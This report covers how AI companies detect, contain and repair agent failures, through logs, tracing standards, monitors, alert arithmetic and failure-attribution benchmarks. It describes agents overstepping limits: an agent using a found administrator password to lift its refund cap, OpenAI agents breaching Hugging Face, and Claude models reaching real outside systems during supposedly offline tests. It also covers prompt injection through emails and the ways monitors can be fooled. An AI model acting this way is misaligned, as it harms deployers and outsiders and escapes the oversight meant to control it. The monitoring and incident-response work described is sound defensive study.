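# How AI companies can help detect, contain and repair failures of AI agents: monitoring, incident support and reporting

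## What counts as an AI agent failure, and who can act on it?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system, that it uses to take a series of actions with little human direction. A person gives it a goal, such as dealing with the week's refund requests, and the agent works out the steps and carries them out. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a division of autonomy in which the user alone sets the goal and the agent is free to choose the means. That freedom makes agents useful, but it is also why their actions can surprise their users.

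Agents spread quickly from 2024 onwards. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that 24 were released or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. A chatbot usually does harm when somebody acts on what it wrote, whereas an agent can itself delete files, send messages or pay out money. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) lists cases in which agents leaked sensitive information and wiped companies' code. It also cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five firms already using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

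Noticing such events, stopping them, repairing the damage and learning from it is a separate task from preventing them. The companies that supply agents have many of the means to do it.

### Kinds of failure

An agent fails when its actions depart from what the people who put it to work wanted or allowed. If a fraudster tells an agent to commit fraud and it does, the agent has been misused but has not failed. A failure that causes harm is an incident, and one that could have caused harm but did not is a near miss.

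Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The simplest failure is a mistake, where the agent misreads the returns policy and refunds goods that nobody sent back. The shop permitted every action the agent took, so the refund looks irregular only to someone who knows what the right refund was.

An agent can also go beyond its permissions. Suppose the shop caps refunds at $100, and the agent finds an administrator's password in a file and uses it to raise the cap. Reed and colleagues warn that an agent may break free of a constraint that blocks its goal. They cite a July 2026 report in The Times that an OpenAI agent had hacked another company's platform, Hugging Face, by itself.

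Agents can also fail because someone manipulates them. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or a customer's email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Staufer and colleagues report that security researchers found several such weaknesses in Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, in 2025. If an email tricks a shop's agent into paying out money, the shop's staff may see only an ordinary refund. A company that supplies the same agent to a thousand shops is more likely to notice that the same odd email has reached forty of them.

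Finally, some faults affect every customer of a model. If an updated model misreads dates, all the shops that rely on it will issue wrong refunds on the same morning, and each will at first think the problem is local. The fault begins as an ordinary mistake, but because it affects many customers at once, the company that provides the model is best placed to catch it.

### Who can see, stop and repair what

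An agent usually involves several organisations. A model developer trains the underlying model. A product vendor builds the agent around it, adding instructions, tools and controls. Infrastructure providers run the servers, databases and payment services the agent acts on. All of these companies are vendors in the broad sense. The deployer is the organisation or person that puts the agent to work, usually a vendor's customer. (Reed and colleagues call this party the "user" and keep "deployer" for the firm that adapts the model.) An affected outsider is someone who is harmed by an agent but has no contract with its vendor or deployer.

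The table below shows what each of them could typically do in the refund example. The activity log in the second row is the stored record of an agent's inputs, commands to tools, outputs and, if the vendor keeps it, written reasoning.

| Party | Can see | Can stop | Can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Requests to the model and its replies across many customers, as far as contracts and privacy rules allow | A faulty model version, or a customer's access to the model | The model, but not the shop's accounts |
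| Product vendor | The agent's steps, through the activity log | One agent, or every copy of it | The agent's settings, and any action for which the vendor built an undo function |
| Infrastructure provider | Commands that reach its own systems, without the reasons for them | Accounts, access keys and pending transactions | Data from backups, and payments still open to reversal |
| Deployer (the shop) | Orders, stock and complaints, and so whether a refund was right | Its own agent, through the vendor's controls or by withdrawing its passwords | Its own records, and its customers' losses |
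| Affected outsider, such as a stranger whose card the agent charged | The harm, and often nothing about its cause | Further charges to the card | Its own losses, at its own expense |

One company may fill several of these roles. With ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI controls the model and the software around it, and can see how the agent is working. By contrast, HubSpot's Breeze agents run on OpenAI's models, and HubSpot's business customers configure them. Staufer and colleagues observe that in such products, the platform cannot foresee every setting in which a customer will use the agent, and the customer cannot inspect the underlying model.

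Reed and colleagues conclude that nobody in the chain has complete information. Developers know their models' limitations and common faults but not how customers will use them, and the firms that use agents may never hear of those faults. This is partly because of commercial secrecy. But some risks arise only when one company's component is combined with another's, so neither company could have disclosed them beforehand.

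One view is that responsibility for acting on a failure should follow control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats a working AI system as a stack of layers, from computing hardware to the records of the system's conduct, and proposes that whoever controls a failed layer be liable for it. Being recorded as the system's owner would not by itself make the deployer liable for layers it does not control. The proposal deserves serious consideration because, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes, software suppliers have in some settings pushed risk management onto users who lack practical control. But knowledge matters too, since only the deployer knows what a correct refund looks like. Reed and colleagues would keep primary responsibility with the regulated business that uses the agent, and would hold its suppliers to account according to their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity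 to prevent harm. That division seems sounder, provided that companies along the supply chain share what they know.

Information about an agent failure often reaches others only if the vendor sends it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of legal powers to halt AI systems, found that in almost every legal instrument it covered, the knowledge needed to decide on a stop comes from the regulated firm. Only one Korean and one Vietnamese provision had triggers independent of the company. How quickly everyone responds to a fault inside a model may therefore depend on how soon the vendor notices the fault and whom it tells.

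### Resilience, and the stages of an incident

No company can prevent every failure, and researchers now use the term "resilience" when they discuss what happens afterwards. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm along a chain: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to a wider impact. The paper groups society's responses by the stage at which they act. In the shop example, avoidance would keep the agent away from large payments, defence would hold a wrong payment before the money leaves, and remedy would recover the money before the shop misses its own bills. The paper defines an initial harm roughly as an event that would by default leave somebody worse off, so a good enough remedy can reduce the final impact to nothing.

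Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to adapt, which means repeatedly identifying and assessing risks, identifying and assessing possible responses, then implementing the chosen ones and measuring whether they work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it more broadly, as a society's ability to resist harm from AI, absorb it, recover from it and adapt afterwards. Resisting harm is largely prevention, so the abilities to absorb harm, recover from it and adapt matter most after an agent has failed.

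Support for this idea has grown as incidents have increased. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, made resilience a fourth pillar of safety research, alongside risk assessment, developing trustworthy systems, and control. It cites the insufficiency of prevention efforts so far, and predicts that frontier AI will cause some incidents even with safeguards in place. It also identifies a particular weakness for agents: the shared infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour is less mature than the methods of establishing an agent's identity, which are converging.

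In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) raise the objection that talk of resilience can make harm sound inevitable and leave the people downstream to adjust to it. They respond by asking what companies contribute. A company adds to society's capacity to cope when it gives users monitoring tools or helps them respond to an incident. It adds to society's capacity to adapt when it publishes information that lets others avoid the same failure.

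For a single incident these ideas come down to four stages:

- Detection runs from the start of the failure until someone recognises it.
- Containment runs from that moment until the agent has stopped.
- Recovery restores data, money and service. It may include a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state.
- Learning means finding the cause, changing the system and telling others who run the same risk.

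### Why a vendor's measures matter beyond its customers

When an AI agent fails, some of the harm falls on people other than the customers who pay for it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that those harmed by AI are often third parties, groups or society at large, rather than the system's users. For example, browser agents work on websites whose owners may have no relationship with the agent's developer and no way to negotiate terms with it. These owners can block traffic, but they cannot read the agent's activity log or switch it off.

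Customers of different vendors can also depend on the same underlying models. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so an outage or a decline in one model's safety can affect many products at once. This concentration also means that a developer that traces a fault after one customer's complaint can correct it for all customers, including those who hadn't noticed it.

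Vendors have their own reasons to invest in this. Customers dislike unreliable agents, and Jackson argues that firms and countries should judge AI by its net benefit after subtracting the cost of incidents, including those caused by other people's AI, which would make resilience a competitive advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that self-interest may not be enough, because the benefits of resilience are spread widely, which can lead each party to spend too little on it. Evidence on disclosure fits this concern. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents with the US securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

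### A simple account of loss

How much is faster detection worth? A rough answer needs only four quantities:

Loss = damage per hour × (detection time + containment time) × (1 − share recovered)

Suppose the shop's agent issues 60 wrong refunds an hour at $50 each, losing the shop $3,000 an hour, and staff need one hour to stop the agent once they have recognised the failure.

| Detection time | Total running time | Loss before recovery | Loss if the shop recovers 80% |
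|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 11 hours | $33,000 | $6,600 |
| 1 hour | 2 hours | $6,000 | $1,200 |

Early detection with no recovery costs the shop $6,000, and late detection with good recovery costs it $6,600. Early detection and good recovery can therefore partly substitute for each other, though the shop does best with both. Quick containment also becomes more valuable as detection improves, because containment takes up one hour in eleven of the running time when detection is slow and half of it when detection is fast.

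The formula assumes that the shop can recover the same share of the money however late it detects the failure. This understates the loss from slow detection, because customers spend their refunds over time. If the shop could recover only 40% after ten hours, the late-detection loss would be $19,800 instead of $6,600. The formula also assumes a steady rate of damage and leaves out the cost of false alarms. It hardly applies to some harms, such as leaks of private information, which nobody can take back once strangers have copied it.

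The calculation is different when the damage is over almost at once. If an agent takes ten seconds to delete a database that would cost $100,000 to rebuild, the loss is the same whether staff notice after one hour or ten, so multiplying an hourly rate by the time until somebody noticed would be meaningless. The loss is $100,000 × (1 − share recovered), which comes to $5,000 with a backup that restores 95% of the value and the full $100,000 without one. An agent created this situation when it deleted data at the software company PocketOS.

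Faster detection helps a little in such a case, since it shortens the shop's closure and may prevent the loss of another database. A check before the command runs can prevent the loss entirely. Once the command has run, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether its effects can be reversed. Jackson draws a related point from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents become inevitable in complex systems whose parts are so tightly coupled that there is little slack to detect and correct an error. Agents act quickly, and often inside such systems, so vendors cannot assume that a person will have time to intervene.

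### How far to trust the evidence

The best evidence would come from comparing the losses of real deployers that have a given measure with those of similar deployers that lack it. Simons and colleagues don't answer even the simpler question of whether companies with more such measures have fewer or milder incidents, and leave it to future research. The existing evidence comes in four forms, which differ considerably in what they can establish about AI agents.

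Controlled tests rank first. Researchers run agents on the same tasks with and without a measure, or they plant known failures among harmless activity to test a monitor, which is software or a person that checks an agent's activity for signs of failure. Because the researchers know the right answers, they can count both missed failures and false alarms. The weakness is realism, since planted failures may be easier to spot than those nobody imagined.

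Replay tests come next. In these, someone runs a monitor over the records of a past incident to see whether it would have raised an alarm. These tests use a real failure, which is a clear advantage. But the people who choose the incident and adjust the monitor already know what went wrong, and an alarm in a replay does not show that anyone would have read it in time. Replaying only the incident also does not show how often the monitor would have interrupted harmless work.

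Accounts of single incidents rank third. Such an account can show that a type of failure happens, how long people took to notice it and which repairs worked. It cannot show what would have happened under other arrangements, and the company that writes it often has a stake in how readers see the incident.

Studies from other industries rank last of the four kinds of evidence about agents, although some are the strongest as research because they measure actual injuries or losses over years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on such studies, from fields such as disaster planning and health, when it suggests that resilience measures can improve recovery, but it finds little concrete evidence of their effect on AI. The findings may not transfer to agents. A practice that helped a hospital or an airline may have depended on trained staff, a strong regulator or failures that unfolded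 slowly enough for people to respond, and an agent's deployer may have none of these.

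## How do companies monitor agents for failures?

Companies monitor agents mainly by checking their activity logs, and many of those logs are still poor.

### What an activity log records

Suppose a customer emails the online shop to say that her $40 kettle arrived cracked and to ask for a refund. The shop's agent might handle the request in six steps, and a full activity log would contain roughly the following.

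| Step | What the agent does | What the log records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receives the email | The time, the text, the agent's name and version, and an identifier for the conversation |
| 2 | Asks its model what to do | Which model answered, how much text went in and out, and the reply: a request to look up the order |
| 3 | Looks up the order | The tool's name, the order number, the result, the time taken and any error |
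| 4 | Asks the model again, adding the order and the returns policy | As in step 2, plus the model's written reasoning if the vendor keeps it |
| 5 | Issues the refund | The tool's name, the amount and the payment service's answer |
| 6 | Replies to the customer | The message, and why the run ended |

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that developers build around models, gives a similar list. It adds every time the agent reads or writes to its memory, and summary figures such as error rates and step counts.

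A busy shop's log mixes entries from thousands of conversations, so the software links related entries into a trace. Each operation has a record, called a span, with start and end times, labels and a pointer to the operation that triggered it, called its parent. In the kettle case, the whole run is the parent, and the model calls and tool calls are its children. Someone investigating a wrong refund can follow the pointers back to the email that led to it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can export traces like this, which link each user's prompt to the model requests and tool actions that followed.

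Tracing across several companies' software works only if they all label the same things in the same way. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sharing traces, now has conventions for AI agents. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* set standard names for operations, such as invoking an agent or executing a tool. They also standardise the labels for the agent's identity and version, the conversation, the model, the type of error and the number of tokens (the fragments of text that models process). The monitoring company Honeycomb uses the conversation label to combine an agent's separate steps into one timeline.

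The conventions require every agent span to name the operation and the model's provider, but most other labels are conditional or recommended. Recording the text of messages is opt-in, with a warning that it is likely to contain personal data. A log kept on the minimum settings might therefore show that the agent ran the refund tool, but not the amount refunded or the email that prompted the refund.

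As of April 2026, the conventions still had "Development" status, which means that labels can change. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI conventions in each of five successive releases, including a new name for the model provider label. A monitor that searches for the old name will find no matches in newer records.

### Where the records fall short

A common format is of little use if agents do not produce the records. The frameworks developers now use to build agents do not consistently generate the records that enterprises need for monitoring, according to *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, a report by the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, academics and civil society groups. Engineers use "observability" to mean how well outsiders can tell what a system is doing.

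Part of the reason may be that frameworks handle recording differently. OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* explains that some have recording built in, while others require developers to add separate software.

*Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) lists eight features missing from Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents. Developers had to keep requesting a log of recent entries and search it for their own messages. The platform had no linked traces, searchable history or alerts about unexpected behaviour. Someone looking into last month's refunds could easily find that the log entries were gone.

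*Two-thirds (64%) of Enterprise Leaders and Engineers Rushed AI Agents* (Monte Carlo, 2026) reports a survey that included 165 people who build agents at large organisations. Only 47% said they could easily trace a failure from end to end, and 52% said they discovered problems through customer complaints. Monte Carlo is a data company that sells monitoring, so it has an interest in such findings, but they agree with the Partnership's.

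Records are least complete where several agents work together. *The CASE Framework* (2026) reviewed monitoring and control products and found that only 14% could even partly monitor interactions between agents, such as an error spreading from one agent to the next. For each of the other three kinds of capability it examined, the figure was above 80%.

Even a complete trace does not show whether the agent did the right thing. For example, a payment service will return a success code for a refund that nobody was owed. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that such a code, which is enough to count an ordinary web service as healthy, is no evidence that an agent acted correctly. A failure may also appear many steps after its cause. An out-of-date memory that the agent reads at step 3 may do no visible harm until step 18, and standard spans do not record how up to date a memory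 was.

### Four kinds of monitor

The simplest monitor is a fixed rule. The shop could flag every refund above $100, any use of an administrator's password and any run that calls the same tool fifty times. Rules take little computation and are fast enough to check before each action, and staff can see at once why an alarm went off. But a rule covers only what its author thought of, and a $40 refund for a kettle that was never cracked would trigger none of these rules. The agent must also be unable to change the rules or the settings they use, since an agent that can raise its own refund cap can get around a rule that depends on the cap.

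Anomaly detection does not require anyone to foresee the failure. The monitor learns what an agent's activity normally looks like and flags departures from it. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) does this with entropy, a measure of how evenly activity spreads over the possible options:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p), where p is the share of activity that each option receives

Suppose half of the refund agent's tool calls normally look up orders, a quarter check the policy and a quarter issue refunds, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. If a fault makes the agent issue refunds in 90% of its calls and split the rest evenly between the other two, entropy falls to about 0.6 bits. The monitor raises an alarm based on this drop alone, so it doesn't need information about what each tool does.

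The paper's own test was small, with three tasks each run once per framework. According to the paper, the same value can also mean different things depending on the task and the available tools. After a product recall, for example, a surge in refunds would be appropriate. Another weakness of the method is that the baseline will include the mistakes of an agent that has misread the returns policy since its first day.

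A third option is to have a second AI model review the agent's proposed actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, with instructions about what to flag. Unlike the first two monitors, this model can compare the customer's email with the returns policy and judge whether the refund makes sense. If the agent writes in its reasoning that the cap is in its way and that it will look for an administrator's password, the monitor can raise an alarm before the agent logs in. But each review uses computing power, a malicious email that fooled the agent may also fool the monitor, and two similar models may misread the policy in the same way.

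Finally, a company can check the results of an agent's work rather than its actions. For example, a nightly program could compare the day's refunds with the warehouse's list of returned goods and the photographs that customers sent. This is often the best way to catch honest mistakes, because it works however convincing the agent's reasoning was. However, it catches failures only after they have happened, and it needs data that usually belongs to the deployer.

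### Live and offline monitoring

Any of these monitors can run live while the agent is working or offline on stored records. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) describes most observability tools as inherently retrospective, meaning they collect data for later inspection and do not influence the agent as it runs.

A live monitor has the great advantage that it can block an action, but its checks slow the agent down. If each check takes two seconds and a task has thirty actions, the customer waits an extra minute. The monitor must also judge each action on what has happened so far, so its decision on step 3 can't take step 18 into account. False alarms are also a problem because they interrupt legitimate work.

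An offline monitor can read an agent's whole run, along with evidence that arrived later, such as a complaint. The company can use it overnight or on a selection of records. It cannot block the agent's actions, but it can help the company end an ongoing failure sooner, such as a series of wrong refunds. After a sudden deletion, it can only identify what was lost.

Live checks therefore belong before actions that cause immediate damage, while offline review suits faults that build up or appear late. Many deployers need both.

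### How much monitoring does a task need?

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025) offers a framework for deciding where live monitoring matters most. Its contributors include academics and staff of OpenAI and Microsoft. It defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or passes the matter to a person. Under the framework, the need for such monitoring depends on three factors, including the agent's "affordances", meaning what its design enables it to do.

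| Factor | Less need for live monitoring | More need for live monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Scheduling, summarising, writing website text | Sensitive personal or financial data, health and safety, critical code, legal liability |
| Reversibility | Work in a test environment | Moving money, deleting data, sending messages |
| Affordances | Fixed tools and workflows, memory of a single episode | Free choice and chaining of tools, lasting memory, extended planning |

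An agent that writes the shop's product descriptions is on the left in the first row, and staff can correct a poor description the next day. The refund agent moves money and sees customers' payment details, so it needs live checks even if it has a fixed set of tools. The Partnership adds that no single control catches everything, and recommends layering controls before and during actions and across steps.

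The framework ranks tasks well, but a company must still decide how to weigh the factors. Reversibility probably deserves the most weight in choosing between live and offline monitoring, because it determines whether a later alarm is still useful. Vendors can also change it more easily than the other factors. If the payment system holds every refund for a day before releasing the money, an overnight review can stop many of the same bad refunds as a live monitor.

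Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, argue that companies do not yet choose what to monitor this way, but according to their engineering budgets. (Srikumar leads the Partnership's AI safety programme.) The problem is becoming more urgent because, by their figures, the share of agents' tools that take actions, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

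One objection to monitoring is that companies should instead constrain agents, by confining them to sealed environments and limiting their powers. The reply is that constraints work only against failures that someone predicted, and monitoring is for the rest. This seems right, although constraints also reduce the amount of monitoring needed, because nobody has to monitor powers that an agent lacks.

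### The arithmetic of alerts

Serious failures are rare, which makes alarms hard to use. Three measures describe a monitor's performance. Recall is the share of real failures it flags, the false positive rate is the share of harmless runs it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real failures.

Suppose 10 of a million agent runs are failures, and a monitor has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. These numbers are invented, and measured rates vary between monitors and tasks. The monitor catches 9 of the 10 failures, but it also flags 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless runs, which is about 1,000 false alarms. Its precision is 9 in 1,009, or just under 1%. If a person needs five minutes to review each alarm, the staff will spend about 84 hours finding nine failures.

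A second reviewer, perhaps a slower and more capable model, can filter the alarms first. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

| Arrangement | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| With a second reviewer whose errors are independent | About 8 | About 10 | 45% |
| With a second reviewer that repeats many of the monitor's errors | About 8 | About 300 | 2.6% |

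In the middle row, the staff's work falls to an hour and a half, but about one more failure goes undetected. This assumes the two reviewers make mistakes independently. If the same odd but harmless refunds confuse them both, the second might keep 30% of the false alarms instead of 1%, as in the last row. Two models from the same family, with similar instructions, are quite likely to have this problem. A different kind of evidence, such as the warehouse's records, should be more independent.

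Companies can also reduce false alarms by monitoring only some runs. Suppose 8 of the 10 failures occur among the 50,000 runs that move money. Applying the first monitor to those runs alone would catch about 7 failures, with 50 false alarms instead of 1,000. The company would miss about two more failures than if it monitored every run, but those would be in runs where failures presumably matter less.

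Srikumar and Nguyen report that computer security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. Companies that monitor agents could have the same problem, and alerts about agents may be harder to review. A security analyst can often recognise an intrusion, but deciding whether an agent was right to reject a loan applicant takes someone who knows about lending.

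### What vendors sell or include

Vendors have added a lot of monitoring to their products in 2026, though much of it is records for customers to examine themselves. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced in October that customers could get traces from the company's hosted agents, API and software kits. Its kit for building agents can export Anthropic's standard set of details: which tools an agent called, how long each model request took, how many tokens it used and where failures occurred.

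Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes a similar export for the company's business agents. The export includes every message, model call and action, plus quality scores and user feedback.

Other products sit between the agent and the outside world. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes a gateway, in public preview, that records every model call and tool call passing through it. The records include the identity behind each tool call and whether a policy blocked the call. Developers don't have to add recording code to each agent, and the agent does not write the record itself. The gateway cannot record actions that bypass it.

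Some vendors also supply the monitor. Grafana Labs now sells "watchers", according to a company announcement published in Estado de Minas' *Grafana Labs traça caminho para operações agentivas* (2026). A customer describes in plain words what matters, and the watcher learns normal patterns from the system's records and reports changes with evidence. Snowflake has announced a product in which a second model will check agents' live traffic for invented answers and other poor responses.

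A company that buys such a tool still has to decide who will act on its alarms. In a survey of 2,050 engineers and IT staff by the software company Splunk, 38% said their organisation had not decided who was responsible for monitoring AI, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026). An agent stuck in a loop, calling an internal system thousands of times a minute, may look like a performance fault to the engineers and an attack to the security team. If neither team is responsible for the problem, detection will be slow however good the records are.

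### Cost and privacy

Monitoring agents is expensive. Their traces are longer than those of ordinary software, because one request can set off dozens of model calls, searches and retries. In Splunk's survey, 57% of organisations said they spent more on observability, not only of AI, than on the infrastructure it monitored. Using a second model to read everything adds to the cost. Srikumar and Nguyen note that Anthropic's classifiers, which check model outputs for policy violations, at first raised the cost of running the model by over 20%.

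Companies can save money by keeping only a sample of the records, as network engineers have long done. Kovrr's *OTel Report 2026* (2026) explains why sampling works for finding recurring problems but not rare ones. Dapper, a tracing system, kept one trace in 1,024, which is enough to find a slowdown because slowdowns recur and a later sample will include one. But if 10 runs in a million fail, sampling at that rate has only about a 1% chance of capturing any of them.

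A better way to save is to select records by risk, keeping every record of an action that moves money or deletes data and sampling the rest. The same approach works for monitors. Anthropic cut the overhead of its classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and reserving the heavier analysis for the small part that looked risky. Those classifiers detect forbidden content, and an agent's mistakes may be harder for a light check to spot, so the saving for agents could be smaller. The result still weakens the claim that checking everything must be too expensive.

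Privacy is a harder objection to logging. A useful log of the refund agent contains customers' names, complaints and purchases, and logs of other agents can contain more sensitive information. *Soei* (2026), which describes a logging system for coding agents, reports 1,326 records containing secrets in data from real sessions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that exhaustive logging can intensify the surveillance of workers and collect more about people than any dispute would require. It adds that affected outsiders may never see the trace, and that better records can look like accountability without giving anyone more power to intervene or obtain a remedy.

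Vendors can strip out passwords and personal details as records arrive, delete the text after a set period and limit who may read it. Snowflake keeps stored prompts behind access controls that the customer sets. Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector* explains how some business customers can send the full record of Claude's work in Microsoft Office to a system they run, so they control the record's encryption and how long they keep it.

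These measures answer much of the objection, but the last one has a drawback. If each shop holds its own records and the vendor sees none, the vendor cannot notice that forty shops have received the same malicious email. A reasonable compromise is for customers to keep the text and send the vendor only operational details, such as tool names, error rates and numbers of refunds. The vendor could then detect a sudden change across many customers and ask them to look at the messages behind it.

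## How accurately do monitors catch agent failures?

A monitor with 90% recall would be very useful, but most measured scores are lower, and they depend heavily on the task. One task is recognising that a run is failing, which the shop must do before it can stop its agent. Another, for which researchers have published more tests, is finding the step that caused the failure so that the vendor can fix it.

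### Finding the step that went wrong

Suppose three agents handle a shop's refunds. The first reads the customer's email and order, the second applies the returns policy, and the third sends the money. The shop wrongly refunds a kettle bought two years ago. The third agent sent the money, but the error began when the first agent misread the purchase date. Researchers call tracing a failure to its source "failure attribution".

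Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the task a precise definition. Take a failed run, correct one agent's action at one step, and let the later steps follow from the correction. If the run now succeeds, the error was decisive:

Δ(i, t) = 1 if the original run fails and the run with agent i's action at step t corrected succeeds; otherwise Δ(i, t) = 0

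More than one error can pass this test. The payment agent could also have saved the shop's money by refusing to pay. The researchers therefore treat the earliest decisive error, here the misread date, as the cause.

The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents that were trying to answer real-world questions. Three experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure. This took 84 hours in all, or about 27 minutes per failure, and each expert was at first unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels. The researchers then had language models do the same task by reading the log all at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly splitting it and choosing the half they judged to contain the mistake. The best scores were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. On logs from a hand-built system, the best method found the right step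 less than 9% of the time.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) ran a broader test, using 148 traces of agents doing research and coding tasks, in which human annotators had marked 841 errors. Models had to identify the location and type of each error. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% overall, with 18% on the research traces and 5% on the coding traces. Part of the difficulty was the length of the coding traces, which averaged over 600,000 tokens. Three of the eight models could not process them.

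### Better scores in 2026

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, gave 126 of the Who&When failures to eleven language models. GPT-5.5 did best, naming the right step in 45.2% of them, against 12% for random guessing. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, scored between 45% and 50% in repeated runs. These results are only loosely comparable with those from 2025 because Zhao and colleagues left out the logs from the hand-built system, which had been harder. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that follows an error from step to step. It beat the methods it was compared with on both parts of the benchmark, but naming the step remained much harder than naming the agent.

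On TRAIL, most of the improvement came from changing how the model reads the trace. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge each step separately, then added checks on the run as a whole. The same model did far worse when it read each trace in one go, scoring 14.6% on the research traces and 1.4% on the coding traces. The researchers work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software, so independent replication would be welcome.

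| Test | What the score counts | 2025 result | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Failures for which the model named the right step | 14.2% | 45% to 50%, without the hardest logs |
| TRAIL, research traces | Flags with the right location and type | 18% | 61.6% |
| TRAIL, coding traces | Flags with the right location and type | 5% | 63.8% |

The TRAIL percentages are closer to precision than to recall. They give the share of a method's flags that match a human label, so a method that raises few flags could score well while missing most of the 841 errors. They also average over errors that vary widely in importance. About 42% of the errors in TRAIL involve bad formatting or a failure to follow instructions. System failures are rare, but Deshpande and colleagues point out that some can be catastrophic.

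The human labels are also open to question. Madvil and colleagues describe a trace in which an agent sent the same kind of malformed command at four steps. The annotators blamed the tool for the first two and the model for the others. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that models seem bad at attribution largely because benchmarks accept only one right answer, when a failure may have several causes. This objection is fair when the aim is repair. The shop could prevent another bad refund by fixing the agent that reads dates or by adding a check before payment. The paper recommends roughly that engineers get a shortlist of likely causes from several models, which might serve them well.

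Another solution is to plant the errors, so that the cause of each failure is known. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, which succeeds the 2025 benchmark and contains 12,326 failed runs. Its creators made each one by inserting one error into a successful run, and kept the result only if the run then failed.

However, planting faults in real runs can leave traces of the editing. When Zhao and colleagues did this, a simple check for such traces could identify every fault in one of their two sets. They declined to treat scores on either set as evidence about monitors. In another of their tests, of whether agents had unnecessary powers, a rule that looked only at the order of the list got a perfect score on one source of data. A high score on artificial failures may therefore reflect how the researchers built the test more than how well the monitor works.

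### Recognising failure during a run

All these attribution tests use finished runs that contain known errors. A live monitor has to judge runs while they are still in progress, and most of those runs will be fine.

Zhao and colleagues tested this by showing detectors the first 25%, 50% and 75% of a run, and then the whole run. They scored each detector by how often it would rate a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. On tau-bench, a set of customer-service tasks much like the shop's, the best detector averaged 0.645. Even on complete runs, no detector scored above 0.67.

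Scores were higher on coding tasks, with a best average of 0.818. However, failed coding runs tended to be shorter, and a detector that used only the size of the run scored 0.794 after the first quarter. This detector would be of little use in practice, because the size of the first quarter indicates the length of the whole run, but someone monitoring a live run would not know when a quarter of it was complete. After controlling for size, the researchers could not tell whether information about how the steps depended on each other improved detection.

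These detectors looked at features such as the number of steps and the links between them. A language model that compared the customer's email with the returns policy might do much better, but the early-warning tests did not include one. The tests give reason not to rely on simple statistical detectors for a refund agent, but they don't show how well live monitoring works in general.

### Replaying the incidents of 2026

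OpenAI is one of two companies that have run monitors over the records of their own incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began on 11 July, and staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that August that its current monitor, which reads agents' reasoning and actions, would have paged security staff more than a day before the breach. The page would have come at least nine days before the actual discovery. In preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews risky actions in OpenAI's coding product, Codex, flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI gave no false positive rate for either monitor.

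An alert helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network scanning. Responders traced it to agents taking the same kind of test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alarm is false.

Anthropic published more detailed figures in September 2026. It had found four incidents in which Claude models got into outsiders' real systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access, and it replayed three of them. The table names each incident by the model involved.

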